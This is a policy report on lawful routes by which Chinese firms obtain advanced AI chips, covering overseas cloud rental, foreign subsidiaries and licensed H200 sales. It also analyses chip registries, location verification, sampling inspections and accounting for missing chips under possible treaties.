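Chinese companies can get a lot of advanced computing power without smuggling. Smugglers break the law, for example by lying about who will use a server, but a company that uses a lawful route can declare everything truthfully because the law does not cover what it is doing. More inspectors would help against smuggling, but only a new rule can stop a lawful purchase. Since May 2026 Washington has narrowed several of the lawful routes, and some of the earlier deals may not have been legal even then.

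### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese AI developer can train a model without bringing any chips into China. It can rent servers in Malaysia, send its data and code over the internet, and download the finished model. American export law mostly allowed this until November 2026. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that BIS decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that its regulations did not cover computing power provided through the cloud. The chips had to be in Malaysia legally, but their owner needed no licence to let a Chinese customer use them.

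From April 2024 to February 2026, Aivres, a Californian server manufacturer, shipped Southeast Asian buyers at least $5.6 billion worth of advanced technology. Computers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips made up over $3 billion of that, according to *New York Times* figures that Asia Times cites. Kommersant's *CBS* (2026) names two recipients in Malaysia, Megaspeed and Aolani, which provided cloud services to Chinese companies including Alibaba.

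At about $31,000 per chip, the average in the Supermicro case, $3 billion would buy roughly 97,000 chips. If they were all B200s, that would be about 240,000 H100-equivalents. Blackwell servers probably cost more than that average, but at one and a half times the price, the total would still be about 160,000. The known smuggling cases on Epoch AI's list total 282,000. Some chips may be counted in both totals, because Megaspeed is on the list.

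Even a perfect register of chip locations would not show this kind of use. Suppose a Malaysian data centre has 10,000 registered chips, and inspectors confirm every serial number. In March the operator rents the chips to a local bank. In April it rents them to a Singaporean company that is secretly working for a Chinese developer. No chip has moved, so the register is the same in both months. Inspectors would need the operator's customer records to notice the change, and would then have to find out who was behind the Singaporean company.

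The operator can see how many chips each customer reserves and for how long. A customer that keeps thousands of chips working together for weeks is probably training a large model. But governments get this information only if the operator reports it, either voluntarily or because the law requires it.

Renting would also complicate a treaty that capped each country's computing power. The same 10,000 chips could count towards Malaysia's total because they are located there, Singapore's because the customer is based there, or China's because the actual users are there. If the treaty counted only by location, a country could exceed its cap by renting chips abroad.

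### How far the November rule restricts renting

BIS's rule of 19 November 2026 controls the export of chips but not the rental of computing power. An exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows that the data centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China.

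Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s.

That is tiny compared with the clusters that American companies use for their leading models, but it is enough to train a model like DeepSeek's V3. DeepSeek reported that training V3, which it released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on chips about as fast as H100s. A cluster of 760 H100s could do that much computing in about five months.

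The threshold applies to one data centre or to several that are linked to share work. A Chinese company could therefore rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators without any operator needing a licence. Training a single model across all ten sites would be slow and awkward, but running a finished model for customers would be much easier because each site could answer requests independently.

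Under the rule, a data centre also needs a licence if it starts providing this much computing power to Chinese companies after its chips arrive. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain one or face future export restrictions. The Bureau of Industry and Security judges applications case by case and exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers. This exemption may be hard to police because the same chips can run recommender systems and train language models, so the operator would have to know what its customer's software was doing.

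Some early evidence suggests the rule is having an effect. *Report sheds light on China ties of some US-based Nvidia partners* (Deutscher, 2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that Nvidia told manufacturers to stop shipping servers with its chips to four Southeast Asian countries. It also cites a CNBC report that an unusually large number of Nvidia chips, including thousands of B300s, have been for sale since the announcement. These chips were apparently meant for data centres with Chinese customers. If so, Chinese companies had accounted for much of the region's demand.

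The rule applies to exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, so it does not seem to cover a Chinese company that rents chips in a data centre in the United States. Wiley's lawyers write that the rule narrows BIS's old position on cloud computing but does not entirely overturn it.

The Remote Access Security Act would go further by extending export controls to remote access. Representative Michael Lawler introduced it in 2025, and the House passed it by 369 votes to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reported that the act had passed only the House when BIS announced its rule. The act is not one of the three chip bills that AIAIAI.FYI listed in December's defence bill. It would still matter after the November rule, because BIS can withdraw its own rules without the vote in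 Congress needed to repeal a law.

A weaker bill, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced it in June 2026, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). The bill could help honest companies that are unsure about a customer, but a company that earns most of its revenue from one suspicious customer is unlikely to report it.

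### Chinese-owned buyers outside China

Chinese companies can also buy chips through subsidiaries in other countries. BIS has required licences for such sales since November 2023, but for about a year it was unclear whether the requirement still applied to the most powerful chips. The AI Diffusion Rule had moved it into the same section of the regulations as a new worldwide licence requirement, which BIS later decided not to enforce. An exporter could therefore conclude that the older requirement had lapsed too, and that a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary could buy Blackwell chips without a licence.

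The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, rejected that reading. Sources disagree about whether the rules had contained a loophole. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reports that the Commerce Department created one in May 2025, and that nobody knows how many chips went through it. A BIS spokesperson quoted by Quartz (2026) described the guidance as a clarification of requirements "in place since 2023". If the spokesperson is right, any unlicensed sales in the year before the guidance were violations.

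The guidance lets genuine data centre operators keep using, storing and servicing their chips "until further notice" if they otherwise follow the regulations. Morrison Foerster's lawyers say the November rule makes "contestable" assertions about whether earlier deployments with Chinese remote users were legal. A company that bought chips openly in 2025 may therefore not know whether it broke the law.

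The guidance applies to all destinations "outside the United States", so it does not cover a Chinese-owned company that buys chips in California. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026), published on 25 November, found that at least two of Nvidia's Californian customers have Chinese owners. C4ADS did the analysis behind the story.

RiCloud AI is a San Jose company owned by Yuxing InfoTech of Shenzhen. Its status as a preferred partner of Nvidia gives it access to high-end chips and technical support. *CBS Investigation* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia counts its sales to RiCloud as domestic in its filings. According to Kommersant, American authorities have not accused RiCloud or its parent of any violation.

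Deutscher reports that RiCloud recently signed a $120 million deal to lease Nvidia servers to a Taiwanese whiskey company. The deal is worth almost 200 times the company's profit last year, which was $609,000. The company is an unlikely final user of so much computing power, and a record that ended with its name would reveal little about who was using the servers. The deal is not evidence of wrongdoing, because the company may have found investors for a new business.

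The second company is Aivres, the manufacturer whose servers went to Megaspeed and Aolani. It is a subsidiary of Inspur, a Chinese company on the Entity List, and it used the Inspur name until the United States added companies in the group to that list in March 2023. Aivres itself is not on the list, so it could keep buying Nvidia's chips in California and exporting servers despite the severe restrictions on its parent.

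Partial ownership is harder to deal with. CBS News' *Nvidia "core" partner is part-owned by China, has links to its military* (2026) describes a Southeast Asian company that is partly owned by the Chinese government and works with four blacklisted Chinese entities. The May guidance covers companies with a Chinese headquarters or ultimate parent, and a minority stake might not make the Chinese government a parent. The November rule requires exporters to check for direct and indirect Chinese ownership or control, but a seller that finds a 20% stake still has to decide whether it needs a licence.

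### Licensed sales of the H200

With H200s, Washington has chosen to let some chips into China. The January 2026 rule in the Federal Register does not approve any particular sale, but it lets BIS consider applications that meet several conditions:

- Sales to China must not delay American orders or use foundry capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for users in the United States.
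- Total shipments of a product to China and Macau must not exceed half the amount shipped to customers for use in the United States.
- No prohibited or military user may receive the chips.
- The recipient must check its own customers and prevent unauthorised remote access.
- Every shipment must go through independent testing in the United States before export.

The limit on total shipments still allows large sales to China. Nvidia reportedly held about 700,000 H200s at the end of 2025. To sell them all to China, it would have to ship 1.4 million to American users. Those 700,000 chips would give China slightly more computing power than Epoch AI's median estimate for all the chips smuggled there through 2025 (660,000 H100-equivalents).

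If Nvidia sold H200s to a Chinese-owned data centre in California, the chips would presumably count as being for use in the United States. Every two of them would then allow one more H200 to go to China.

Chips licensed for sale are not always delivered. No H200s had reached China by April 2026, so a tracker that counted licences as deliveries would have greatly overstated China's supply.

After delivery, enforcement depends heavily on the Chinese buyer. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) explains that a buyer that rents out computing power must screen its users for blacklisted companies and links to foreign militaries. That is a lot to expect of a company that may answer to the Chinese government, since the rule is meant to exclude China's military. Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips*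 reports that an investigation of two approved buyers found empty offices, unknown addresses and ties to sanctioned military suppliers. An empty office could belong to a purchasing company whose servers are elsewhere, but BIS should at least know where those servers are before it relies on the company to screen its customers.

The AI OVERWATCH Act, which is in the same pending defence bill as the MATCH Act, would give Congress the power to review licences like these. The SCALE Act, another bill on chip exports, is not one of the three chip bills in AIAIAI.FYI's list.

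### What a production tracker would see

A system that followed every chip from the factory to its first data centre would see more of these routes than an investigator looking for smugglers, because the companies involved have less reason to hide the hardware. It would miss different things in each case:

| Route | What the tracker would record | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Renting abroad | Each chip, its owner and its data centre | The customer using it, and that customer's real owner |
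| Chinese-owned buyer abroad or in the United States | The buyer and the delivery address | The Chinese parent, unless someone also traced ownership |
| Licensed H200 sale | The number of chips and the approved recipient | Resale inside China and use by a prohibited customer |

Ownership should be the easiest gap to fill, because investigators can find much of the evidence in company records. C4ADS and CBS investigated the ownership of Nvidia's partners this way, without the power to demand documents. Renting is the hardest gap to fill, because customers can change every day and a foreign operator's accounts are private.

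### Whether to leave these routes open

American companies earn money from these sales, and the US government wants other countries to use American technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that aim alongside the new restrictions. Chinese developers who rent Nvidia chips also keep writing software for those chips, so they have less reason to switch to Huawei.

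A better argument for allowing some renting is that it keeps the chips outside China and produces records. If a Chinese developer rents from an American cloud company, the company can see how much computing power the developer uses and can end the contract. A chip smuggled to Shenzhen produces no such records, and Washington cannot switch it off. Closing every lawful route would probably send some customers to smugglers. That may have happened in 2025, the year of the H20 ban, when Epoch AI estimates that smuggled computing power tripled.

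Gottheimer objects that China should not be able to get round export controls by "simply renting what they can't buy". Ending the contract also comes too late if the developer has already finished training, because it can keep the model and run it on other chips. The records are useful only if the operator knows who its customer really is and shares what it knows. A large American cloud company may do both, but a small Malaysian one with a single Chinese customer is much less likely to.

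Licensed sales are harder to defend on these grounds, because the chips end up in China, where BIS cannot easily check who uses them. They might replace smuggled chips, but probably not one for one. If China bought 700,000 H200s in a year and smuggling fell from Epoch AI's 2025 estimate of 480,000 H100-equivalents to zero, the United States would have a much better count of China's chips, but China would still get about 220,000 more than before.

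## Whether registries, inspections and location checks would close the gaps

A register of every AI chip, backed by surprise inspections and location checks, would make it much harder to smuggle new American-designed chips in large numbers. It would do less about chips already in use, and almost nothing about chips made in China unless the Chinese government took part. Most of the technology exists or is probably a few years away, but nobody has published a large test of it against owners trying to cheat.

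### The full system, step by step

Article VI of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would follow new chips from factory to data centre, and Scher and Thiergart list the tools that inspectors could use along the way. Put together, the proposals give a system like this:

1. Every company that makes advanced logic dies or high-bandwidth memory, or packages them, declares its factories to an inspection body.
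2. Inspectors visit the factories, interview employees, audit inventories and install cameras. They check that each factory has the capacity it declared.
3. The foundry, the memory makers and the packager report what they shipped and received, and inspectors match the records.
4. Each finished chip gets a serial number and an entry in a register, which lists its owner and location.
5. Owners report every sale or move, and the recipient confirms that the chips arrived.
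6. Inspectors keep checking that the chips are still at their final site, in person, by camera or remotely.
7. If inspectors cannot follow a factory's output, it stops making AI chips until they can.

Suppose a packager ships 10,000 chips to a server maker, which builds them into 1,250 servers and sells them through a distributor. The data centre confirms that 1,100 servers arrived. At present nobody would routinely notice that 150 were missing, but the register would show that the distributor was their last known holder, and the distributor would have to explain where their 1,200 chips are.

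The record fails if the distributor and the data centre collude, because the data centre can confirm all 1,250 servers while 150 of them are on their way to Shenzhen. The chain of custody therefore depends heavily on step 6.

Scher and Thiergart rated many of these tools in November 2024. They considered all of the following highly feasible, but expected some to take much longer to develop than others:

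| Tool | Time needed | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Register of chip owners and locations | under 1 year | honest reports, or a way to check them |
| Counting chips by their identifiers | under 1 year | access to the data centre |
| Satellite pictures | under 1 year | a building that looks like a data centre |
| Joint monitoring of data centre entrances | under 2 years | a permanent foreign presence |
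| Location checks based on reply times | 2 to 4 years | a secret key that stays in the chip |
| Chips that reveal tampering | 1 to 5 years | new hardware, or temporary access to old chips |

These ratings assume strong political will, so they show only what engineers and inspectors could do once governments agree. They also assume that the opponent is a government willing to spend billions of dollars on cheating. A location check that only has to catch commercial smugglers could be ready sooner.

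### Giving each chip an identity

A serial number on a sticker is a poor way to identify hardware. In the Supermicro case, the defendants allegedly needed only a hair dryer to move serial numbers onto replicas.

A better identity is a private key, a secret number that the manufacturer stores inside the chip. The register holds a matching public key. An inspector checks a chip by sending it a random number, which the chip signs with its private key. The inspector then uses the public key to confirm that the signature is genuine, without learning the private key. The random number is different each time, so a recording of an old answer won't pass.

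Nvidia's H100 already has a private key, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could protect such a key from a well-equipped government laboratory. Anyone who extracted the key could use it to make a cheap computer impersonate the chip, and the register would show nothing wrong while the chip was used somewhere else.

### Location from the time of a reply

The same exchange can show roughly where a chip is, because no signal travels faster than light:

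Greatest possible distance = signal speed × reply time ÷ 2

Light covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server sends a chip a question and receives the signed answer 10 milliseconds later, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Light in optical fibre is about a third slower, which reduces the limit to 1,000 kilometres. The 1,500-kilometre limit is safer, because the chip's owner could use a radio link, whose signals travel almost as fast as light in a vacuum.

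A data centre in southern Malaysia could reply to a server in Singapore within a few milliseconds. The Chinese island of Hainan is about 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 13 milliseconds. Using a small computer in Malaysia to forward the requests to Hainan would not shorten the delay, because the signal would still have to travel to Hainan and back.

Checking a chip's location by its response time works much less well near a border. Hanoi is less than 150 kilometres from China, so a server there would have to receive the chip's reply within about 1 millisecond to rule China out. Any time the chip spends calculating its signature counts as distance, so 4 milliseconds of calculation adds 600 kilometres to the maximum possible distance. According to TechSpot, the engineer Tim Fist expects the method to identify the country a chip is in. That seems right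 for Malaysia but optimistic for northern Vietnam.

A chip's owner can slow its answer down but cannot speed it up, so a fast answer is strong evidence of where the key is. A slow answer could come from a busy network as easily as from a smuggled chip, so investigators would have to follow up many false alarms. Using several servers in different directions would reduce the number of false alarms, as long as the owner controlled none of the servers, since an owner could make a server report a false time.

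A missing response is harder to interpret, because a chip must be connected to the internet to respond and some legitimate owners keep their most sensitive computers offline. Other owners will have chips that are broken or still in their boxes. The rules would need a deadline for the first response after delivery, because a smuggler could otherwise ship the servers to China without ever switching them on in Malaysia. With a 30-day deadline, thousands of chips that had not responded would have drawn attention to a scheme like the one alleged in the Supermicro case before the auditors arrived.

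A location check, like a register, doesn't show who is renting the chip. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that the pending defence bill would also make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips. Enforcing that would depend on the data centres' customer records.

### How many servers to check

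Inspectors do not need to test every server to find a large fraud. If a share *f* of the servers are fake and inspectors choose *n* at random from a large site, then:

Chance of picking at least one fake = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

With 5% fakes and 60 servers checked, the chance is 95%. But inspectors also have to recognise a fake when they see one. If they recognise only one in five, checking 60 servers exposes the fraud just 45% of the time, and an inspector who only reads labels might never expose it. The number of checks needed for a 95% chance rises quickly:

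| Share of servers that are fake | Inspectors recognise every fake | Inspectors recognise one in five |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60 | 300 |
| 1% | 300 | 1,500 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 15,000 |

Fake chips should be easy to recognise if the server is running. Inspectors can have each chip produce a signature and complete a calculation that only a real AI chip could finish in time. If the servers are in a warehouse, inspectors should be able to take a random sample to somewhere with enough power and cooling to run them, and a refusal would be a reason for suspicion.

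Sampling is much worse at finding small thefts. Suppose a site has 2,000 servers with eight chips each, and two servers are fake. The 16 missing chips would be enough for the largest cluster of H100s that Scher and colleagues would allow outside monitored facilities. Inspectors would have to test about 1,550 servers to have a 95% chance of picking at least one fake, so it would be simpler to test them all.

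Inspections must also give the owner no time to prepare. A company with two data centres could show inspectors the same servers at both, unless the inspectors visited both on the same day or sealed the servers after the first visit. Cameras and guards at the entrances would help, and Scher and Thiergart cite the nuclear arms treaty START, which provided for continuous monitoring, as a precedent.

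### The Chip Security Act

The United States may soon require some of these checks by law. As introduced in May 2025, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a looser version in March 2026, by a vote of 42 to 0 according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*.

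The committee's version gives Commerce a year and accepts a wider range of "chip security mechanisms". In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who has no legal background, points out that location checks are only one of about four options, and that Commerce chooses among them. Another option is "periodic" on-site audits, a wording that would allow visits on a fixed schedule. A third is a statement from the company itself, according to *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026).

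A rule that accepted written statements or scheduled audits would probably not have stopped the alleged Supermicro scheme. Location checks and surprise visits would have been far harder to get around.

The wording Rehman quotes covers chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. It seems to leave out chips that stay in the United States, including those that Chinese-owned companies buy and use in California. It would cover chips already abroad only if they changed hands or moved to another country.

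The act is part of the same pending defence bill as the MATCH Act, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). If the act passes, its effect will depend on Commerce's rules.

### What Nvidia and Google can already do

Nvidia announced its Fleet Intelligence software in December 2025. It lets customers monitor their chips across several data centres and could show which country the chips are in, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). Nvidia would not say whether the software could prevent smuggling. Software that reports to the customer is little use against a customer who smuggles chips, unless Nvidia or a government also receives the data and the customer cannot turn the software off unnoticed.

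The industry's public position is more cautious than what Nvidia reportedly says in private. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsored the act and has designed chips, told *MIT Technology Review* that Nvidia's representatives had responded to the same requirements by saying "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request to confirm this, and Newsroom America adds that the representatives never put it in writing.

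Other evidence supports Foster. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the act, reports working prototypes on H100s, and *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) also mentions demonstrations on that chip. Two sources told Reuters that Google's parent company, Alphabet, tracks its own AI chips in a similar way to protect them from theft, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*.

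These examples are good evidence that the timing method works when the owner cooperates, but much weaker evidence that it works when the owner wants to falsify the result. Alphabet both owns and operates its chips, so it has no reason to extract their keys.

### Back doors, security and cost

Foreign customers worry that a chip that reports to an American server might have a back door, a hidden way for an outsider to get into a system or control it. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that Nvidia treats this worry and tracking in general as the same commercial problem, because both make customers trust Nvidia less. The Chinese government also opposes location verification. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Beijing attacked the Chip Security Act and two other chip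 bills as a threat to global supply chains.

A location check that times a chip's answer does not require any control over the chip. It needs a key and a small program, and it reveals little beyond the chip's identity and rough distance. But Chinese buyers have some reason to fear that stronger measures will follow. Reuters reported in 2025 that Foster's original plan would also have stopped unlicensed chips from starting up. The later draft described in CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* avoids mandatory kill switches and prohibits features that would weaken a chip's security, but it leaves stronger measures, such as slowing chips down, for a later study.

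The security concern is more serious than the political argument about back doors. Attackers can target any program that answers messages from outside, and a flaw in software on millions of chips could affect many companies at once. Designers can reduce the risk by making the program very small, publishing its code, and limiting it to answering questions about location.

Industry groups also call the tracking requirements burdensome, and in their letter they asked Congress for a full review of feasibility and standards before any law is passed. Answering one query a day takes negligible computing. Following up false alarms, running trusted servers and replacing chips whose keys leak would cost more, though probably still little compared with $31,000 per chip. The largest cost to Nvidia could be lost sales to customers who prefer chips that don't report their location.

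### Chips and countries the system may miss

Each tool has different trouble with old chips, Chinese chips and governments that refuse inspections:

| Tool | Chips already sold | Chips made in China | States that refuse inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory records and register | Only if owners register them or old sales records lead to them | Need China's consent | Cover imports up to the border |
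| Random inspection | Works at declared sites | Needs China's consent | Does not work |
| Location checks | Work if the chip has a key and the owner installs the software | Need China's consent and suitable chips | Work while owners keep the chips connected |
| Halting production | Too late | Only China can order it | Exporters can stop selling |

**Chips already sold.** If owners registered 95% of the world's roughly 20 million leading AI chips, about a million would remain unregistered. Scher and colleagues propose looking for these using sellers' records, mandatory reporting, electricity data, surprise inspections, informants and intelligence agencies. Honest owners could install location software on chips that have cryptographic keys. Smugglers would not, but each chip located this way would leave investigators one fewer to find.

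Scher and Thiergart describe a stronger option for old chips, which is to seal each one in a box with a small secure processor. Opening the box would destroy the chip. They expect the boxes to take one to two years to develop and about another year to manufacture and fit. Inspectors need temporary access to each chip to fit a box, so this method can only track chips they have already found.

Untracked chips already in use will become less of a problem as they fail or their owners replace them with faster ones. That is a reason to start registering new chips now, even if the old ones stay untracked for years.

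**Chips made in China.** Even a location system that stopped all smuggling would not affect Huawei's chips, because no American law can put a key that Americans trust into them. Epoch AI estimates that the chips Huawei makes in 2026 alone will have about a third more computing power than all the chips smuggled into China through 2025.

Under a treaty, inspectors could count Ascend chips at the packaging plants and fit them with the same sealed boxes. Each country would have to trust that the other had not hidden a back door in the secure processor. The processor can be much simpler than an AI chip, so its design is easier for both sides to examine. Each side could also take apart randomly chosen boxes from the production line.

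**States that refuse inspectors.** The United States has a lot of influence over countries that depend on imported chips. It can make inspections a condition of each licence and stop shipments to buyers whose chips it cannot find. Governments are more likely to carry out this threat than to stop a factory, because stopping one buyer's shipments costs far less. Location checks can also run from a server in a neighbouring country, without any visit. The host country's cooperation is needed to find out why a chip has stopped responding.

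China is much harder to pressure because it makes its own chips and could refuse both inspectors and imported chips. Satellites can show new buildings, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that satellite images can distinguish AI data centres from others. Searching for data centres might work if only sites with more than 50,000 chips mattered. Scher and Thiergart also suggest tracking the hundreds or thousands of specialists who know how to design and make advanced chips, which would be more useful for detecting a secret programme than for counting its chips.

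### Trials that would show whether the tools work

The trade groups want location checks validated at a global scale before the law requires them. The CAIS Action Fund calls this a Catch-22, because they also oppose the deployment that would provide the evidence. Smaller trials could settle most of the technical questions first:

- **Deceiving the location check.** Put 1,000 chips in several countries, including some near the Chinese border, and pay a skilled team to make 300 of them appear to be somewhere else. If all 300 attempts fail, the success rate for attacks like those is probably below 1%. The other 700 chips would show how often honest owners cause false alarms.
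- **Extracting the key.** Give independent laboratories a few dozen chips and a large reward for each key. At Epoch AI's estimated prices, a smuggled chip sells for roughly $15,000 to $31,000 more than it cost. If extraction costs more than that for every chip, most commercial smuggling stops being profitable. A government could still afford it.
- **Spotting fake servers.** Hide 100 replicas among 1,900 real servers and send in inspectors who do not know how many there are. Repeating the trial with the power off would show how much of their success depends on running the machines.
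- **Breaking the chain of custody.** With the companies' permission, remove small batches of chips between the packager and the data centre, and measure how many days pass before anyone notices. Some trials should include a recipient who falsely confirms delivery.
- **Finding old chips.** Choose 1,000 serial numbers at random from Nvidia's 2023 sales and try to locate every chip. If investigators find 900, about 10% of that year's chips are unaccounted for, with a margin of error of about 2 percentage points.

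If the reports about Alphabet's tracking are right, its records should show how often working chips in a large fleet fail to respond to location checks or appear to be in the wrong place. Alphabet could provide this data without a trial, and the Commerce Department needs it to estimate how many inspectors a worldwide system would require.

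## How many missing chips a tracking system could tolerate

No register of millions of chips will be exact, and how large an error a government can accept depends on why it is counting. To slow a rival, it could lose track of several hundred thousand chips, perhaps more than a million, and still roughly succeed. To enforce a ban on large AI training runs, it could miss about 32,000 H100s under the most permissive limit that treaty designers have proposed, and about 32 under the strictest. The best public count leaves about 3.4 million H100-equivalents that researchers have not matched to a particular company or to China.

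### How nuclear inspectors handle missing material

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares a chip register to nuclear material accountancy, in which the operator of a plant has to show where its uranium or plutonium went. At the end of each period, inspectors work out how much is missing:

Material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

The same calculation works for chips. Suppose a cloud company starts the year with 50,000 chips, buys 20,000 and scraps 5,000. It should have 65,000 left. If inspectors find 64,400, 600 are missing.

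Whether 600 missing chips is a lot depends on what someone could do with them. For nuclear material, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses a "significant quantity", roughly the amount that might be enough for a bomb after losses in manufacturing. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or enough highly enriched uranium to contain 25 kilograms of uranium-235.

Some nuclear material is nearly always missing on paper, because nobody can measure liquids and powders exactly. The IAEA's safeguards glossary gives an expected error of 0.2% for a uranium enrichment plant and 1% for a plant that extracts plutonium from used fuel. If an extraction plant handled 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, a typical error would be 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. Accounting alone could not show that no plutonium had been diverted from such a plant, so inspectors also use cameras and seals.

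The IAEA also considers how quickly a thief could use the material. Turning plutonium metal into bomb parts would take about 7 to 10 days, while low-enriched uranium would take 3 to 12 months. Inspectors therefore need to discover missing metal much sooner.

### Where the comparison fails

Chips are easier to account for than plutonium in one respect, because inspectors can count them one by one. The IAEA expects no separate items, such as sealed fuel assemblies, to be missing, and investigates any other result. A chip register should meet the same standard, because measurement error would not explain the 600 missing chips.

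The number of chips removed from service is probably the least reliable figure in the sum. If 5% of the world's roughly 20 million leading AI chips failed each year, owners would write off a million each year, and an owner who wanted to hide working chips could report them as scrap. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues therefore counts a broken chip as a working one until inspectors have certified its destruction.

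Chips also lose most of their value within a few years, whereas a missing kilogram of plutonium would remain just as dangerous.

The biggest difference from tracking plutonium is that nobody has agreed how many chips are dangerous. Physics largely determines how much plutonium a bomb needs, but the number of chips needed for a dangerous AI model depends on the algorithm, the time available and what people consider dangerous. Four treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training runs above limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 arithmetic operations, a thousandfold difference.

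Scher and colleagues propose the lowest of these limits, about a third of the computing used to train DeepSeek's V3. They calculate that 16 H100s would need two years to reach it, while 1,000 would need 12 days. Under their draft, governments must update their registers at least every 90 days. At the same speed per chip, 130 missing H100s could finish a banned training run between two updates.

These times assume that the chips run very efficiently. DeepSeek's reported figures for V3 imply that it needed about three times as many chip-hours for the same amount of computing, so a realistic figure might be closer to 400 H100s. That is still fewer than the 600 chips missing in the earlier example.

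### What the global count leaves out

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate the world's stock of leading AI chips at 20.2 million. Of these, 15.7 million belong to companies that researchers can name and 1.12 million to Chinese buyers. The other 3.36 million have owners that are unknown or too small to be listed separately in the data.

The figures come from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* and are probably H100-equivalents, although Koopmanschap and Barten call them chips. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI estimates that designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The number of chips is unlikely to be the same, because newer models count as more than one H100 each and older ones as less than one.

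An error of 1% in this count is about 200,000 H100-equivalents. These would hardly matter if they were spread among thousands of small companies with a few dozen each, but a secret project that had them all could reach even the 10^27 limit in about two months, or six or seven months at DeepSeek's efficiency. Epoch AI's best guess is that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so the secret project would have at least a twentieth as much computing power as the three combined.

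Epoch AI's "Other" category includes smaller cloud companies, government-backed projects, businesses that buy their own chips and scientific laboratories, so its 3.36 million chips are not necessarily hidden. One of the cloud companies, CoreWeave, publicly rents out chips and has data centres with 850 megawatts of capacity. If each H100 needs 1 to 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, CoreWeave could have 600,000 to 850,000 H100s and might alone account for about a fifth of the category.

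Smuggled chips are probably in the same category, because Epoch AI's figure for China covers only official sales. Epoch's median estimate of smuggled chips, 660,000 H100-equivalents, would be another fifth. Koopmanschap and Barten think that researchers could trace much of the remainder, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

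That limit is too low if a known owner is hiding chips. A Chinese company could buy 100,000 chips openly and move them to a secret military site, and the count would still correctly list them as Chinese. Knowing who owns chips also reveals little about where they are. Epoch AI finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own 71% of the world's AI computing power, but these companies have data centres in many countries and rent much of that computing power to other companies.

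The delay between sale and installation creates another apparent gap. Epoch AI assumes that chips start running about three months after they are sold, which means that only about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents were in use at the end of 2025. The other 4 million were on their way to data centres or waiting to be installed. An auditor who compared chips sold with chips in use on the same day would find more chips "missing" than the whole "Other" category contains.

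If a treaty gave inspectors access to sales records and data centres, they could probably account for most of the 3.36 million chips within months. They would then have to find out whether the rest were in forgotten storerooms or in a secret data centre.

### Finding hidden data centres

Inspectors who cannot find chips in the records could look for the buildings that house them. Epoch AI has identified data centres containing about 15% of the world's leading AI chips, using permits, company documents and satellite images. That is far below the 78% for which it can name a company, partly because it looked only for the largest sites. Epoch AI warned, in a passage quoted by 404 Media, that many data centres under 100 megawatts "could add up to significant levels of AI compute".

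In satellite images, Epoch AI looks for cooling equipment, backup generators and electrical substations. Cooling equipment is the most useful clue for telling data centres from other buildings, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, but it becomes less distinctive at smaller sites:

| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling | Time to reach 10^24 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | about 1 day |
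| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers, also common at hospitals and hotels | 12 days |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air-conditioning units beside a shipping container | 117 days |

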